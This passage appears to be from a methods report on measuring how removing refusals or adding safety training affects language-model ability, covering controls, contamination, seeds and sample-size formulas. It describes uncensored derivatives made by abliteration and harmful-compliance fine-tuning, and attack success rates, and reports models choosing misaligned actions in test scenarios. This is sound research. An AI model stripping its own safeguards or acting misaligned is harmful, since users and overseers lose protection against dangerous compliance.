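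Repeating each search with several seeds shows how much the outcome varies between runs. The number of runs matters as much as the number of questions. If the damage from editing has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the earlier invented example, one run could easily differ from the average by more than a point, even with unlimited questions. It would take about 18 runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average loss of 1 point at the 5 per cent significance level.

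The report should give the average of all runs as well as the best one. The average estimates what a typical attempt does to a model, while the best shows what a maker can achieve by trying repeatedly. A researcher could estimate the average for models already on Hugging Face by drawing derivatives at random from a complete list made on a fixed date. That would remove selection by popularity, but not selection before upload.

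FAR.AI, a research organisation, has built software for evaluators who want to edit models themselves. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used it on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters to find out how much more dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards. Because they tested families of models at many sizes, the results don't depend on which derivatives users downloaded.

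Dombrowski and colleagues also measured knowledge separately from willingness to answer. They used harmless multiple-choice questions related to hazardous subjects and counted the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have refused to answer, so that a refusal couldn't count as a wrong answer. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to 85 per cent for the largest, and removing the safeguards made no significant difference to accuracy.

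They conclude that Meta's safety measures mainly reduce compliance without affecting capability. That is convincing about what remains in the model, but it doesn't establish that safety training didn't reduce capability. The toolkit tunes some of its settings automatically, so evaluators who use it still need to log the versions it discards.

### Controlling for extra training

If a maker removed refusals and also trained the model on new data, the right comparison is with a copy of the original that received the same training but kept its refusals. The scores in this table are invented.

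| | No extra training | Extra mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals kept | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Refusals removed | 59.5 | 61.5 |

The retrained derivative scores 1.5 points higher than the original but 0.5 points lower than the retrained copy that kept its refusals. The 0.5-point loss is the effect of removing refusals. Testing all four models also shows whether the training works equally well with and without refusals. For a merge, the control is the same merge made with the unedited original.

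A fair comparison with a control model requires the maker's training data and settings, and equal treatment of the two models. If the maker tried ten retrained derivatives and kept the best, comparing it with a control trained only once would correct for the average benefit of the training, but not for the chosen model's luck or its above-average gain from training. The researcher should either choose the control from ten versions by the same rule or compare the average results of all the derivatives and all the controls.

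Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments show why such controls matter. They used another model to judge answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Copies fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below their originals. Copies fine-tuned only on safe answers also got worse, including those trained on a set of about the same size. Abliterated copies, which had no further training, scored about the same as their originals. Without these comparisons, the drop in the first group could look like the effect of removing safeguards.

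Fine-tuning itself therefore probably caused much of the loss. The control isn't perfect, because training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues included the control partly to study this unintended effect. A better control would refuse about as often as the original model, so the researcher would have to measure refusals in both.

### Removing the effect of leaked questions

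New or private questions are the remedy for contamination. They must match the public benchmark in subject and difficulty, and both models must answer them under the same conditions. Comparing the results then gives an estimate of how much the public benchmark exaggerated the derivative's advantage:

exaggeration = (D − O on public questions) − (D − O on new questions).

If a derivative leads its original by 3.0 points on GSM8K and by 0.5 on new problems, the public score overstates its advantage by about 2.5 points. Both leaked answers and the choice of a version that scored well by luck contribute to this difference, so a large difference alone doesn't prove contamination. A derivative that its maker published without looking at benchmark scores would be a cleaner test, because it wasn't chosen for a lucky score.

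Keeping questions private prevents leaks, but Xu and colleagues point out that ranking models by noisy scores still overstates the winner's performance (the winner's curse). A maker who can submit twenty versions to a private test and see every score can choose the luckiest. The organiser could prevent this by accepting only one version per maker, or by using one set of private questions for choosing the version and another for the final score.

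### Training with and without safety data

All the remedies so far improve the estimate of what happens when someone removes refusals. Measuring the cost of safety training requires a comparison with the same model trained without it. If both models start from a checkpoint that already has safety training, their difference measures only the effect of adding more. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) tests safety training on Zephyr-7B because that model had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training.

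The researcher must also decide what the second model learns from instead of safety data. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) includes ordinary and safety fine-tuning among its comparisons, each with and without written reasoning, which helps keep a difference in reasoning practice from being mistaken for an effect of safety. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* includes a model whose safety data is mixed with 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback. That tests whether general examples protect ability, but it also increases the total amount of training. UltraFeedback once contained TruthfulQA questions, so anyone who copies this design and tests on TruthfulQA should use a cleaned version of UltraFeedback.

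Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran one of the largest matched experiments. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1 per cent of the training data was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. In test scenarios, this model chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the model without the documents. The average score on seven ability benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points.

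Four points is large compared with the changes in most uncensored derivatives, but it is an upper figure across Tice and colleagues' comparisons, and it concerns documents about AI behaviour, not training to refuse. Tice and colleagues later gave every model the same 150,000 safety examples while teaching it to follow instructions, so none of the finished models can serve as a counterfactual without refusal training. They did give all the models the same practice with multiple-choice questions, so differences in familiarity with the test format are unlikely to explain the result.

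*Safety Mid-Training* found gains instead of losses. The table shows how its added training stage changed three Qwen3 base models before any fine-tuning. The figures are percentages, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Ability without the stage | Ability with the stage | Attack success without | Attack success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.8 | 58.6 | 30.4 | 8.4 |
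| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 73.1 | 34.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 77.1 | 25.4 | 4.9 |

These gains are probably due largely to the general reasoning problems in the added stage, and to the untreated models not yet having learned to answer questions in the expected way. A fairer control would be a model given an equally long extra stage with ordinary problems in place of the safety examples. The paper also varies the share of safety data in later fine-tuning. With the total amount of data held constant, such a series can show whether ability falls steadily as the share rises, which is more informative than comparing a single pair of models.

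Yoon and colleagues' matched pair came closer to isolating the effect of safety data, but they used it to compare how helpful the answers were, so it doesn't measure the tax on arithmetic or programming. These experiments don't support one general figure for the tax because they measured different kinds of safety training and their control models differed in other ways.

Outsiders needn't train every model themselves. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a series of models trained with progressively more kinds of safety data. Its comparison measures safety after further training on harmless data, not the cost in ability. Attacks succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time with unfiltered data, 43.8 per cent when the training text included only the safest material, and 33.6 per cent when researchers added rewritten versions of unsafe text. Removing unsafe text therefore doesn't by itself produce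 a model "without safety training", since it can unexpectedly make attacks more likely to succeed.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) uses released checkpoints from that project, all with 1.7 billion parameters, to study how abliteration affects models trained with different safety data. Ability tests on similar checkpoints could show directly how well an uncensored derivative approximates the counterfactual model. Suppose the counterfactual model, trained without safety data, scores 62, the safety-trained model scores 60, and its abliterated copy scores 59.5. The tax is 2 points, but the naive estimate, which subtracts the safety-trained model's score from the abliterated copy's, is −0.5.

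Applying the same edit to the model without safety data could help explain the gap. That model has no tax to recover, so if its score fell from 62 to 61, the 1-point loss would be damage from the edit. If the edit did equal damage to the safety-trained model, whose score fell by only 0.5 points, it must also have recovered 0.5 points of the tax. The damage may differ, because a model that never learned to refuse may use the edited part of its weights differently. This test would still be a more informative control than a random edit, and it doesn't require access to a developer's private models.

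### How many questions and models does a test need?

The answer depends on how often the two models disagree. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right and δ the true difference in accuracy, both written as fractions. For a test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, the required number of questions is approximately

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. If the models disagree on 10 per cent of questions and the true difference is 1 point, n is about 7,800. The models would then disagree on around 780 questions, and the better model would be expected to answer 429 of them correctly and the other model 351. The standard error of that 78-question gap from chance alone would be about 28.

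| Questions on which exactly one model is right | To detect 0.5 points | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 15,700 | 3,900 | 970 |
| 10 per cent | 31,400 | 7,800 | 1,950 |
| 20 per cent | 62,800 | 15,700 | 3,900 |

If the two models disagree on 10 per cent of questions, a test using all 1,319 GSM8K questions can reliably detect a difference of about 2.4 points, and one using Young's 500 can detect about 4. Few single benchmarks are large enough to detect the half-point average loss that Young found across 42 versions, so it helps to average over many versions and benchmarks. Giving the two models different questions would require far more of them, about 25,000 for each model to detect a 1-point difference at 80 per cent accuracy.

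A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish that the tax is zero. With 7,800 questions and 10 per cent disagreement, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the measured difference, so a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a tax of half a point. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so a benchmark with many similar questions from a few sources may need more questions.

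Testing a model on more questions can't correct for an unusual training run. Suppose that models trained on the same data with different seeds vary in ability with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between one model trained with safety data and one trained without it would then have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Even with unlimited questions, a researcher would need at least four such pairs to detect a 1-point drop in ability caused by the safety data, and somewhat more if the variation also had to be estimated from those pairs.

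Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. Four pairs of runs at that scale would take about 160,000 hours. Starting from a shared base model and repeating only the later training would take far fewer hours and suit the question better, since developers usually add refusal training at that stage.
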